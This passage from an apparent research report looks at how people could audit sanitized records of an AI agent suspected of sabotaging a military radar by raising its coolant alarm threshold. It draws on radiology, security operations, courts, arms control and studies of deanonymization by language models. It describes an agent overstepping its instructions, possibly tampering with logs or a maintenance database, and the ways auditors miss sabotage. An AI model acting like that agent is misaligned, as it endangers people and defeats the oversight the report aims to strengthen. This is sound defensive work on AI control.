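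Compartments can hide such links even from people allowed to read full records. When Feynman inspected Oak Ridge, he found that Segrè had noticed large stocks of boxes in one room but not those on the other side of the wall, though the uranium on both sides added to the danger. A reviewer approved for only one radar program is like an inspector allowed into only one of the rooms.

### How much context helps radiologists

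The best measurements of how much context helps come from radiology. Researchers can show the same scan to the same doctor twice, once with information about the patient and once without, and compare both readings with the correct diagnosis. *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) reviewed 16 articles that did this. Overall, doctors were more accurate with the information, and it did not make them significantly less accurate in any of the articles. The benefit was smaller in the ten articles that used patients' real information than in the six that used invented but plausible details.

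Later reviews mostly agree. A more recent one by Yapp and colleagues covered 22 studies, according to Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?* Performance improved in 15 of them, didn't change significantly in six and got worse in one. Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020) reviewed 20 studies in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* and reached similar conclusions, though the effects varied widely. The table gives some of their examples.

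| Scans | Additional information | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 7 cases | A history that suggested the abnormality, instead of an unrelated one | Abnormalities found | 38% | 84% |
| X-rays of 50 limb injuries | The exact place of the symptoms | Overall accuracy | 72% | 80% |
| 226 X-rays of feet | A drawing of where it hurt | Fractures found | 67% | 73% |
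| 247 chest X-rays | A general history | Overall accuracy | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 79 MRI scans of necks | A question about the vertebral arteries | Reports that described the arteries | 0% | 100% |
| X-rays of children with feeding tubes | A question about the tube's position | Reports that gave the position | 31% | 95% |

These studies are of moderate quality at best. Their median score on a standard checklist was 4 out of 9, and the most dramatic result in the table comes from only seven cases. Still, they show a plausible pattern in which information about where to look helped, while a general history sometimes didn't. This suggests that a sanitizer would help reviewers more by keeping the sensor's name, `coolant_out`, than by keeping a paragraph of harmless background on the site's maintenance practices.

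The last two rows show a different kind of failure. The radiologists may well have seen the arteries or the tube, but they rarely or never mentioned them until someone asked. In an audit, the reason for the flag acts as the question. It directs both reviewers to the alarm, so they may not mention the 14 orders that the agent closed at once, even though the sanitized record shows that command in full.

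Less experienced reviewers may need context most. Schön, Sinzig and colleagues (2022), in *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, asked three radiologists to look for tumors in CT scans of 84 patients, 64 of whom had cancer. At least three months later, the radiologists read the scans again, this time with the information from the original scan request, except any suspected diagnosis. Their overall accuracy in detecting primary tumors rose from 77% to 87%. The radiologist with 15 years' experience improved from 85% to 92%, the one with ten years' from 77% to 83%, and the trainee, with one year's, from 70% to 86%. Only the trainee's individual gain was statistically significant. All three read the scans without the information first, so some of the improvement could be due to practice.

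If the same applies to audits, sanitizing would most hinder the reviewers whom an agency recruits because they are new to the system. An expert on this type of radar might guess the temperature limit, but the AI researcher has no basis for a guess.

Yapp and colleagues explain the benefit of a patient's history in terms of probability. The history gives the radiologist an initial estimate of how likely a disease is, and the image then raises or lowers it. The same reasoning applies to a reviewer who is trying to tell sabotage from an honest error:

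final odds of sabotage = initial odds × P(record | sabotage) ÷ P(record | honest error)

In the sanitized record, an agent opens a bulletin, raises an alarm's threshold without being asked, and cites the bulletin. An agent sabotaging the radar and an agent making an honest mistake would produce this record with similar probability, so the ratio of the two probabilities is roughly 1. A reviewer who thought an error was a hundred times likelier than sabotage before reading the record should still think so afterward. The reviewer can be certain that the agent exceeded its instructions, but has almost no evidence about why.

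Seeing the missing text of the bulletin would only partly help a reviewer. If the bulletin covered a different model, the reviewer could rule out that the change was sensible, but still couldn't tell whether the agent had honestly misread the bulletin or deliberately used it as a pretext. To tell these apart, the reviewer would need other evidence, such as evidence that the agent had also read the correct bulletin and ignored it.

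The formula also shows how studies of context can mislead. In the abstract of *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy*, Irwig, Macaskill and colleagues warn that simple comparisons may suggest that prior information makes a test more accurate when the opposite is true, because readers may over- or underinterpret what they see. Information that changes the initial odds can improve a reader's score without helping the reader see more in the image. Similarly, if reviewers learned that an agent had sabotaged two radars last month, they would suspect it more often and might be right more often, without understanding the individual records any better.

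Sanitizing may also hinder reviewers more than the radiology studies suggest. The radiologists lacked information about the patient, but they could always see the whole scan. A sanitizer removes part of the evidence itself, such as the two alarm settings.

### When context misleads

Some information makes reviewers less accurate. Joann Elmore and colleagues gave ten radiologists the mammograms of 100 women twice, five months apart, and included a detailed medical history only once. University of Washington's *Interpreting mammograms* (1996) reports that an alarming history, such as a lump or a family history of breast cancer, led the radiologists to recommend more unnecessary tests for healthy women. An unremarkable history falsely reassured them about women who did have cancer. When the researchers showed five of the cases a third time with false histories, four of the ten radiologists,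 on average, changed a previous diagnosis.

Most of the studies in the later reviews found a benefit instead, but some of them also show that wrong or suggestive information can cause errors. In the seven chest X-ray cases, all nine false alarms were for abnormalities that the history had suggested. In another experiment that Castillo and colleagues cite, radiologists reconsidered their reports on CT scans after reading the referring doctor's request. The new report was less accurate in three of the five cases where the request contained incorrect information.

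The agent's stated reasoning is the part of its record most like a false history. Even after careful sanitizing, "The agent stated that BULLETIN-1 recommends TEMP-2 for MODEL-1" sounds orderly and well supported. The cooling engineer has no temperatures to check it against, and a false history swayed many of the radiologists even though they had the scans.

The strongest case for withholding context comes from forensic science. A fingerprint examiner who knows that the suspect has confessed may see a match where there is none. One remedy is linear sequential unmasking, which the psychologist Itiel Dror helped develop. The examiner analyzes the print from the crime scene and records the findings before seeing the suspect's print. Information irrelevant to the comparison, such as the confession, stays hidden. Elmore and colleagues similarly recommended forming a preliminary opinion from a mammogram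 before reading the patient's history.

Sanitizing might reduce bias in this way by accident. A reviewer who doesn't know which company's model the agent used can't favor that company, and one who doesn't know the site can't be influenced by its reputation. But forensic laboratories withhold information because it is irrelevant, while a sanitizer withholds secret information, which can be essential, as the radar's temperatures are. The agent's explanation is the part of the record most likely to mislead, but it is also among the easiest to release because it contains little that a sanitizer must remove.

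Hiding context until the end can also reduce accuracy. In another experiment in Castillo and colleagues' review, nine readers looked at 64 X-rays of children's chests and abdomens. When they learned the child's history before viewing the X-ray, their accuracy score was 0.745. When they learned it afterwards, they scored 0.693, which was not significantly better than their 0.675 with no history. The history apparently helped mainly by guiding their search.

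The best order for reading an agent's record may depend on who supplied each part. The task, the commands and the reason for the flag come from people or from software that the agent shouldn't be able to alter, and they show reviewers where to look. Reviewers could read these first and write down a provisional judgment, then read the agent's explanation and note whether it changed their minds. A supervisor could see from these notes how often an unverified explanation persuaded someone to clear an action. This procedure adapts the forensic and medical advice, and nobody appears to have tested it on agents' records.

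### Auditors with full records

Restoring every missing fact would not guarantee the right verdict. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave 25 human auditors full records of honest and sabotaged experiments. The auditors achieved an AUROC of 0.59, meaning that a randomly chosen audit of a sabotaged experiment gave a higher suspicion rating than one of an honest experiment about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

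A whole research project is much longer than the radar agent's four commands, so a fully cleared reviewer might well do better on the radar case. But the result means that if reviewers missed most of the sabotage in any future trial of sanitized records, sanitizing might not be the reason. Declassifying the radar's temperatures would let the engineer say whether 85 °C is safe, but it might still leave everyone unsure whether the agent had meant any harm.

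## Tiered review and ways to restore missing facts

The cooling engineer and the AI researcher could close the cases they can judge from a sanitized record and escalate the rest to a fully cleared reviewer. They could also ask for a missing fact, and sometimes get an answer that doesn't expose the rest of the record. No published scheme seems to review defense agents this way, but computer security, banking, the courts and arms control all offer parts of such a scheme.

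### How a case would move between tiers

Someone with access to the full record, or software that follows that person's rules, has to sort the flagged actions before anyone sanitizes them. Some should skip the lower tier:

- cases in which serious harm could happen before a sanitized record is ready
- cases that turn on a secret that nobody may release in any form
- cases in which the agent may have tampered with its own log, because the sanitized record would repeat the false evidence

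The radar case is arguably too urgent for the lower tier, because the agent changed the alarm three days before the mission. The site's staff could restore the 70 °C threshold at once and work out the cause later. But if the bulletin was right, the old setting might cause a false alarm during the mission.

In the remaining cases, a less-cleared reviewer could close the case, ask for a missing fact, or escalate. To close a case, the reviewer should have to name the facts in the sanitized record that make the action harmless. Finding nothing suspicious isn't enough, since the sanitizer may have removed whatever was suspicious. The reviewer doesn't need to be able to declare an action sabotage, because they can escalate on suspicion alone.

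Two reviewers with different skills, such as an engineer and a researcher, could share a case. Both would have to agree to close it, but either could escalate it alone. Suppose the engineer would miss 40% of sabotage and the researcher 30%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both miss only 12% of it. Their mistakes are probably related, though, because the same temperatures are withheld from both.

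A case should also go to the fully cleared reviewer automatically if the agent's explanation contradicts the log, an official refuses to supply a fact that would decide the case, or a time limit runs out. That reviewer would then use the sanitizer's list of placeholders to identify the real radar and read the full record.

### Tiers in security operations centers

A security operations center is a team that watches an organization's network for attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes how these teams usually divide their work. Tier 1 analysts make an initial judgment on each alert, Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden threats and do forensic work.

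Very few alerts come from successful attacks. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analyzed 115 million alerts from the network of an American supercomputing center between 2018 and 2022. The center's nine-person security team faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and 0.01% of them were associated with successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attempts. Another 49% were "benign triggers", in which the software correctly detected activity it was meant to detect, but the activity had a legitimate explanation.

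Benign triggers would be especially hard for less-cleared reviewers to identify. Yang and colleagues note that identifying them depends heavily on knowing the organization, and a sanitizer removes much of that knowledge. The radar alarm could be a benign trigger if the change was sensible.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) traces the flood of false alarms to a result by Axelsson, who showed that when intrusions are very rare, even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms. The same arithmetic applies to human reviewers. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security incidents, estimates that Tier 2 analysts typically recognize 85 to 90% of real incidents and reject 70 to 80% of false alarms when they work under time pressure with incomplete information. Suppose less-cleared reviewers matched the top of both ranges, which is optimistic, and 20 of 10,000 flagged actions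 were sabotage:

| Decision | Sabotage | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 18 | 1,996 | 2,014 |
| Closed | 2 | 7,984 | 7,986 |

The lower tier would spare the fully cleared reviewers about four-fifths of the cases. Fewer than 1% of the cases it escalated would be sabotage. At the bottom of both ranges, it would escalate about 3,000 cases and miss three sabotaged ones.

As with the State Department's cables, high accuracy means little here. In this example, 99.97% of the closed cases are harmless, but if reviewers closed all 10,000 cases unread, 99.8% would still be harmless. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which tests language models at sorting alerts, therefore also reports the share of attacks that a model dismisses and the share of alerts it sends to an analyst. An audit office should report the equivalent figures for its reviewers.

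A model might replace the lower tier of reviewers. The AI agent in *SIR-Bench* recognized 97.1% of real incidents and rejected 73.4% of false alarms. A model on the Top Secret network could read full records, so it might sort cases better than people who see only sanitized ones, unless it shared the weaknesses of the agent under review.

People also have trouble staying alert to rare events. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarizes earlier experiments in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as they became rarer. In another experiment, participants who had trained on a set of alarms that was 52% real later judged a new set better than those whose training set was 12% real. Another found that knowing the particular network helped people more than general expertise did. This counts against an audit scheme that recruits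 people for their general expertise and then hides which system they are reviewing.

In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues observed five junior analysts at a commercial security center during 400 investigations. The analysts looked up the affected computer's behavior in 97% of them. They gathered each of three other kinds of information (whether the alert was relevant, what related alerts existed, and evidence of the attack itself) only about half the time, and often relied on assumptions instead. Sanitizing could remove much of the information they used most. In the group's earlier research, analysts who checked all four kinds in a fixed order had 167% higher odds of classifying an alert correctly, so a similar checklist might help reviewers of sanitized records.

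### Rechecking a sample of closed cases

If a less-cleared reviewer wrongly closes a case, it might never get a second review. Fully cleared reviewers can estimate how often this happens by rechecking a random sample of closed cases against the full records. They should receive the sampled cases mixed in with escalated ones, so that the lower tier's verdicts don't influence them.

If they recheck a fraction *f* of the closed cases and find *x* that were sabotage, the estimates are:

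sabotage missed ≈ *x* ÷ *f*

miss rate ≈ sabotage missed ÷ (sabotage missed + sabotage escalated)

Suppose the lower tier escalated ten sabotaged cases, and a recheck of 10% of the closed cases found one more. The best estimate is that the lower tier missed ten of 20 sabotaged cases, a miss rate of 50%. But one discovery is weak evidence. At the 95% confidence level, it is consistent with anywhere from one missed case (a 9% miss rate) to 45 (82%).

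A sample that finds no sabotage is also weak evidence that the lower tier missed none. If the lower tier had missed ten cases of sabotage, a 10% sample would contain none of them about 35% of the time. The table shows roughly how many of 8,000 closed cases reviewers would have to recheck for a 95% chance of finding at least one case of sabotage.

| Sabotaged cases among the 8,000 | Cases to recheck |
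|---|---|
| 50 | 470 |
| 10 | 2,100 |
| 5 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 6,200 |
| 1 | 7,600 |

As the lower tier performs better, reviewers have to recheck more cases to catch its remaining mistakes. At the bottom of the table, they would do nearly all the work that tiered review was supposed to save.

They could reduce this work by sampling risky cases more heavily. For example, they might recheck half of the closed cases in which an agent changed a safety setting, and 2% of the others. To estimate the total number of sabotaged cases that were missed, they would count each one found in the first group as two and each one found in the second as 50. This works well if most of the missed sabotage is in the first group, but a single case found in the second would add 50 to the estimate.

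An audit office could also plant cases of sabotage, which would let it measure the miss rate directly and might keep reviewers in practice. Kersten and colleagues planted attacks because real ones were too rare, replaying the traffic from ten attacks into the center's sensors with plausible times and addresses. Planted cases test only the kinds of sabotage that the office thinks of, so it still needs the random sample.

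Rechecking also depends on how well the recheckers recognize sabotage. The auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' experiment did little better than chance, even with full records. If recheckers recognize only half of the sabotage they see, the true number of missed cases is about twice their estimate. Rechecking closed cases also can't find sabotage that no monitor flagged. In Yang and colleagues' study of four years of alerts, network alerts could not detect four of the 11 successful attacks. Fully cleared reviewers should therefore spend some of their time on randomly chosen actions that nobody flagged.

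Managers may be tempted to stop such checks when they reveal too much work. U.S. Bank used software to look for signs of money laundering, but the Justice Department said it limited the number of alerts to suit its staffing and had only 32 investigators even when its assets exceeded $340 billion. The bank tested some of the transactions that fell below the cutoff for alerts. It should have reported 30 to 80% of those it reviewed to the government, according to Ncontracts, a compliance company. The bank then stopped the tests because it didn't have enough people to investigate more alerts, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2018). FinCEN (2018), the Treasury bureau that enforces money-laundering rules, found that the bank had willfully broken the law and said the bank's own staff had warned managers about the limits.

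An audit office short of cleared people could make the same choice by shrinking its sample or by making the monitor flag fewer actions. Security teams often permanently narrow the rules that produce too many false alarms, according to *The Exclusion Ratchet*. Someone outside the office should therefore set the sampling rate and approve changes to the monitor.

### Revealing a masked item

The most direct way to restore a fact is to ask for it. American intelligence agencies have a procedure for this when their reports conceal the identity of a "U.S. person", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and certain organizations. For example, the NSA may write "a named U.S. company" instead of the company's name, and a reader can ask the NSA to "unmask" it. A designated official may approve the request if the reader has a need to know and the name meets the agency's rules for release,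 for instance because the intelligence makes no sense without it. Only the reader who asked receives the name.

ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) gives the number of requests across the intelligence agencies, but its 2025 figures leave out one agency, whose numbers were missing.

| Requests to unmask | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 10,693 | 12,613 | 14,174 |
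| Approved at least in part | 9,757 | 11,796 | 13,380 |
| Denied in full | 290 | 300 | 239 |
| Withdrawn in full | 215 | 333 | 381 |
| Pending | 431 | 184 | 174 |

One request can cover many identities. In 2025 the NSA unmasked 24,487 identities, up from 12,873 the year before, in reports based on Section 702, a law that permits surveillance of foreigners abroad. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers' attempts to break into critical infrastructure.

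Agencies can evidently handle thousands of individual requests a year, and they approved about 94% of those from 2025. Perhaps readers ask only when they have good reason, or officials rarely refuse. Either way, an audit scheme should expect a lower approval rate. Masking protects Americans' privacy, and the people who ask already have access to the classified report. The cooling engineer, however, would have only a Secret clearance and be asking for a Top Secret temperature, so an official would first have to lower the temperature's classification.

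Suppose the engineer asks for TEMP-2 and an official reveals that it is 85 °C. Because the sanitized record gives the increase as 10 to 20 °C, the engineer can work out that the old threshold was between 65 and 75 °C. The engineer also learns what the agent claimed the bulletin recommends, because the same placeholder appears in that claim. But the engineer can't tell whether 85 °C is safe without knowing the radar's limit.

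It would be better to ask whether the bulletin covers MODEL-1. The answer would disclose one fact about a supplier's document and no temperatures, and a "no" would show that the agent's stated reason was wrong. A request form could require reviewers to state what they are trying to decide, so that an official can look for the least sensitive fact that would help. Officials would also need to refuse consistently, because if they refused only when a threshold was dangerous, the engineer could learn the answer from the refusal.

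### A cleared intermediary

In certain British national security cases, the judge considers "closed" evidence against a person that the government withholds from them and their lawyers. A special advocate, a lawyer allowed to read the closed material, represents the person's interests. According to the Court of Appeal's guidance in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others* (2009), special advocates can question the evidence and argue for more disclosure, but may take instructions from the person only before reading the closed material.

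The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered the limits of this arrangement in *AF (No 3)* (2009). The case concerned control orders, which restrict the movements of people suspected of involvement in terrorism. Lord Phillips quoted another judge's view that special advocates can usually test whether evidence is reliable, find contradictions and suggest innocent interpretations. But they can't supply an explanation that only the suspect knows.

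The court followed a European ruling that suspects must know enough about the allegations to give their advocate useful instructions. For example, a man accused of attending a terrorist training camp at a stated place and time could offer an alibi without knowing who had informed on him. But the hearing is unfair if the government tells him only in general terms that he is dangerous and its case depends decisively on closed evidence.

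Lord Hoffmann accepted this result with regret. He thought the European judges had made the rule too rigid, since evidence is sometimes so strong that disclosing it would almost certainly make no difference. Lord Phillips agreed that such cases exist, but replied that in many others a judge can't be confident of this, because the suspicion may rest on a misunderstanding that the suspect could clear up.

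The radar audit has a similar problem. The engineer who understands cooling systems can't see the temperatures, and an intermediary cleared to see them may know little about cooling. The engineer could send the intermediary written questions, such as whether the bulletin covers this radar, what the manufacturer's maximum coolant temperature is, and whether the new threshold exceeds it. The intermediary would read the full record and return only what an official approves, such as "The bulletin does not cover MODEL-1, and the new threshold is above the manufacturer's limit."

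The engineer could then rule out the possibility that the change was sensible, without learning any temperature. But the answer discloses that a radar with a mission in the next few days has had an alarm that would sound too late. An enemy might find that more useful than the threshold itself.

An audit scheme probably shouldn't copy the British restriction on later contact, because the engineer may not think of the best question until after the first answer. But the restriction exists because the intermediary's later questions can reveal secrets. If the intermediary came back and asked what happens to a radar's seals at 80 °C, the engineer would learn from the question that 80 °C matters. To guard against this, an official could approve the intermediary's questions as well as the answers.

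The principle in *AF (No 3)* also suggests that a less-cleared reviewer should escalate, rather than close, a case that depends decisively on facts nobody has described to them, however strongly an official assures them that those facts are harmless.

### Official substitutes

In American criminal courts, the Classified Information Procedures Act lets prosecutors ask to replace classified information with a summary, or with a statement admitting the relevant facts that the information would tend to prove. The court must agree if the replacement gives the defendant "substantially the same ability" to make a defense as the original would.

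In the case of Thomas Drake, a former NSA official, a U.S. District Court (2011) explained that the court decides what classified information is relevant and admissible before the government proposes substitutes. An audit could follow the same order, with someone independent listing the facts a reviewer needs before officials look for a releasable version of each. If the sanitizer instead starts with what is releasable, an essential fact could be left out without anyone noticing.

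For the radar, an admission might read: "TEMP-2 is above the maximum safe temperature for MODEL-1." This discloses how two secret numbers compare, but not the numbers themselves. A summary of the bulletin might read: "BULLETIN-1 advises owners of some of the supplier's radars to raise the coolant alarm after installing a new pump. MODEL-1 is not one of them." This discloses no temperatures either, but an engineer who knows the industry might recognize the supplier from the pump.

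The admission is safer to release and answers the question about danger, but the engineer has to trust that its author compared the right numbers. The summary gives the reviewers more to examine. They could ask whether this radar recently had a new pump, or whether the agent could easily have mistaken it for one of the listed models, which would make an honest error more likely.

The legal test would need a small change, since an auditor looks for faults rather than defending against an accusation. A substitute would pass if it gave the engineer substantially the same ability to detect a dangerous or dishonest action as the full record would. A judge applies the test in court, and an audit would need someone equally independent to apply it.

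### Answers of only yes or no

Arms control experts have worked on an extreme version of this problem. A country that agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads has to convince foreign inspectors that the warheads are real without revealing their design. One solution is an information barrier. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes it as an electronic or software layer that hides the measurements and shows the inspector only a pass or fail result.

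In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston distinguish two kinds of test. An attribute test checks an agreed property, such as whether an object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. A template test compares the object with a reference warhead that the inspectors accept as real.

Attributes have to be broad to protect classified details, according to *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017). But a country that knows the thresholds also knows what kinds of cheating the test will miss.

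An attribute test for the radar could be a small program on the Top Secret network that reports only whether the new threshold is above this radar's maximum safe temperature. A template test could check whether the threshold matches the setting on other radars of the same model.

The template test would fail if the agent had changed all the radars in the same way. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that a set of objects presented as warheads could likewise be identical because they are all equivalent to an empty container. Inspectors therefore need independent evidence that the reference is real, and an auditor would need a reference setting that the agent could not have changed.

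Both sides also have to trust the equipment. Glaser and colleagues explain that the inspected country must be sure the equipment leaks no secrets, while the inspectors must be sure it works as designed and reports genuine measurements. The radar program needs both checks. If the agent could edit the maintenance database, it could raise the recorded safe limit to 90 °C, and the program would correctly report that 85 °C was below the recorded limit.

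Glaser and colleagues proposed a way to compare objects without ever recording the secret measurements. They explain it with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number:

1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. In each pair, she puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets.
2. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match.
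3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair.
4. Bob counts both buckets. If the totals are equal, the bags almost certainly held the same number.

Bob doesn't learn that number because he never knew how many marbles the last pair of buckets held at the start. The warhead version uses radiation detectors instead of buckets. The country secretly loads them in advance, and the inspector chooses at random which detector to use on which object. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five. In simulations, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) found that the method could reliably detect missing material while revealing nothing about a genuine warhead. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated key parts of the method in an experiment.

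The method reveals more when a test fails. Marleau and colleagues point out that a mismatch exposes some of what the country loaded into the detectors, and that even slight misalignments could leak information over many measurements. The radar's data are already on a government computer, so an auditor wouldn't need the detectors. But some answers to the radar program's question also disclose more than others.

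Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, measure what an inspector learns by how much closer a result brings the inspector's beliefs to the truth. For a single yes-or-no answer that is always correct, their measure simplifies to:

information learned, in bits = log<sub>2</sub>(1 ÷ *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the reader gave that answer beforehand. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that the new threshold is safe. Learning that it is safe reveals only 0.15 bits, while learning that it is dangerous reveals 3.3 bits, so the scheme discloses the most in the dangerous cases it is meant to find.

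The number of bits doesn't measure how much harm a disclosure could do, so Macdonald and Kemp suggest giving more weight to the properties that matter most. Officials should also choose the questions in advance and limit their number, because five well-chosen questions are enough to reveal which of 32 possible temperatures is the safe limit.

Questions about the agent may reveal less secret information than questions about the radar. The AI researcher could ask whether any document the agent opened gave a safe limit below TEMP-2. A "yes" would mean that the agent had the correct information available and raised the threshold anyway, which makes sabotage somewhat more likely, though the agent may have overlooked the limit. The answer would also reveal that the threshold was above a documented limit, but not any temperature. The researcher could avoid revealing even that by asking instead whether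 the agent had searched for the mission date before changing the alarm.

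## How sanitized records can still leak secrets

A sanitized record can pass every check and still reveal a secret. Leakage is protected information that a reader can recover from sanitized records, alone or combined with other knowledge. The sanitized radar record hides the site, but it still implies that the radar is liquid-cooled and that its supplier publishes bulletins about coolant alarms. Suppose a foreign intelligence officer obtains the record and knows of 40 American radar sites. If ten of them use liquid cooling, and only two of those ten have a supplier that publishes such bulletins, the officer can narrow the search to two sites.

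The intended readers have clearances, so a leaked secret reaches an enemy only if one of them passes it on or somebody steals it. But a Secret network usually has many more users than a Top Secret compartment, and the reviewers may include people who have never worked with the program's secrets. Nobody appears to have measured leakage from sanitized agent records. The closest studies use medical notes, interviews and business questions.

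### Inference from a single record

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, measured how much an attacker with a little outside knowledge can recover from sanitized text. They used patient descriptions from American medical licensing exams and people's conversations with ChatGPT. The test has four steps:

1. A language model splits each original text into single claims, such as "the patient recently lost her job".
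2. The attacker receives three randomly chosen claims about one person, in different words from the original.
3. In the linking step, a search program looks for sanitized records with the same meaning as each claim and picks the record with the most matches.
4. In the scoring step, a language model judges how much of the original's information the chosen record still contains.

The table shows some of the results for the patient descriptions. Usefulness was measured by having a small model answer the exam questions from the sanitized descriptions.

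| Treatment of the descriptions | Information still inferable | Exam questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 69% |
| Microsoft's commercial tool for removing identifiers | 74% | 67% |
| Removal of clues by GPT-4o, in three rounds | 47% | 62% |
| Invented descriptions from a model trained on the real ones | 48% | 61% |
| The same, with differential privacy | 10% | 42% |
| Removal of the whole description | – | 44% |

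The commercial tool lowered the score by only 11 points. It removes explicit identifiers such as names, addresses and dates, but leaves in the patient's symptoms and habits. Exam questions probably contain few names, so the tool may do better on real hospital records. But Xin and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound on leakage, since a better attacker could recover more.

Differential privacy, which did best at preventing leakage, is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what an organization releases. A method *M* satisfies it if, for any two collections *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible outputs *O*:

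P(*M*(*D*) in *O*) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(*M*(*D*′) in *O*)

When ε is small, the output is about equally likely with or without the record, so a reader can learn very little about the record. The usual method is to add random noise. The figures in the table are for ε = 1,024, which is so large that the formal guarantee is practically worthless, but the noise still prevented most of the leakage. It also ruined the text. The model answered fewer questions correctly with these descriptions than with none, presumably because they misled it.

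Differential privacy is a poor fit for reviewing a flagged action because it hides the effect of each individual record, and the cooling engineer has to judge a single record. It would be more suitable for publishing statistics, such as how often agents change safety settings across all programs.

Deleting enough words to hide the subject can also remove much of the text. In *Improving Privacy Benefits of Redaction*, Gusain and Leith (2025) tried to make sensitive sentences statistically indistinguishable from harmless ones. An earlier method had to delete almost 80% of the words to protect the sentences reasonably well. Their method needed to delete only 20 to 30%, but they could estimate the protection, not guarantee it, and they didn't test whether the remaining words were still useful.

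### Language models as investigators

Identifying the subject of an anonymous text used to take a skilled person hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with names and links removed, and let it search the web. It correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names it proposed were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. These users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues think that models mostly use the same clues as a good investigator and that the main change is the lower price. So an approver can no longer assume that nobody will bother to investigate a dull maintenance record.

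Real redacted texts seem harder to trace. Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about people's use of AI after removing identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), a model with web search identified the scientists in six of the 24 interviews that mentioned a publication. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) reports 43 matches across all 1,250 interviews (3.4%). *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53 (4.2%), including some where the model only narrowed the search to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. Nobody outside Anthropic knows who the participants were, so some matches could be wrong.

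The gap between 25% and about 4% suggests that the risk depends heavily on whether a text mentions something that can be found in public sources, such as a scientist's paper or perhaps a supplier's bulletin.

To get more reliable measurements, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people. They tested several defenses on 143 interviews that at least one of their models had traced to the right person. After software masked the names of people, places and organizations, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Replacing revealing details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2%. But some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. Invented temperatures in the radar record might likewise fail to mislead a spy, which is another reason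 not to use them.

In a more promising defense, Wen and Li trained a small model to find the phrases that earlier attackers had relied on, then deleted them. Average accuracy fell to 35.1%, even though the deletions changed only 2.64% of the characters. An approver could similarly have a model on the Top Secret network try to identify the radar from the sanitized record, then remove the details that revealed it.

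The people in these studies had put a lot about themselves online, and there is presumably much less on the web about a Top Secret radar. But a foreign intelligence service also has satellite images, intercepted messages and informants, so these percentages could be too high or too low for an AI agent's record.

### How harmless records add up

Items that are each harmless alone can reveal a secret when combined, an effect called aggregation. Lermen and colleagues measured it by matching Reddit users' comments in a general movie forum with the same users' comments in more specialized ones. The method found the match 3.1% of the time when a user had mentioned only one movie in both places, and 48.1% of the time when there were ten or more shared movies. Both figures are for a setting at which 90% of the proposed matches were right.

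Disguised numbers can also become easier to guess with repetition. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied invented small firms that disguise their prices and costs before asking an online AI model about them. The attacker knew how the disguise worked and what margins were typical in each industry. When the disguise replaced the numbers but kept their relative order, the attacker could use a single question to estimate a firm's profit margin to within five percentage points 25.0% of the time. This rose to 59.4% after 16 questions with the numbers disguised afresh each time.

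Surprisingly, changing the disguise made it weaker, because each new version gives the attacker another independent estimate of the same number, and averaging the estimates reduces the error. With a similar attacker, new disguises exposed 29.4 percentage points more of the margins than one reused disguise did.

The effect is easiest to see with a simpler disguise, in which a firm multiplies its price by a secret random number between 0.1 and 10. One disguised price tells the attacker only that the real price is somewhere in a range whose top is 100 times its bottom. Each new disguised price gives another such range, and the real price must lie where they all overlap. If the firm draws its random numbers evenly on a logarithmic scale, Li and colleagues show that the expected width of the overlap after *n* questions, measured in logarithms, is:

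2 × ln(100) ÷ (*n* + 1)

After 16 questions, the top of the range is typically only about 1.7 times the bottom.

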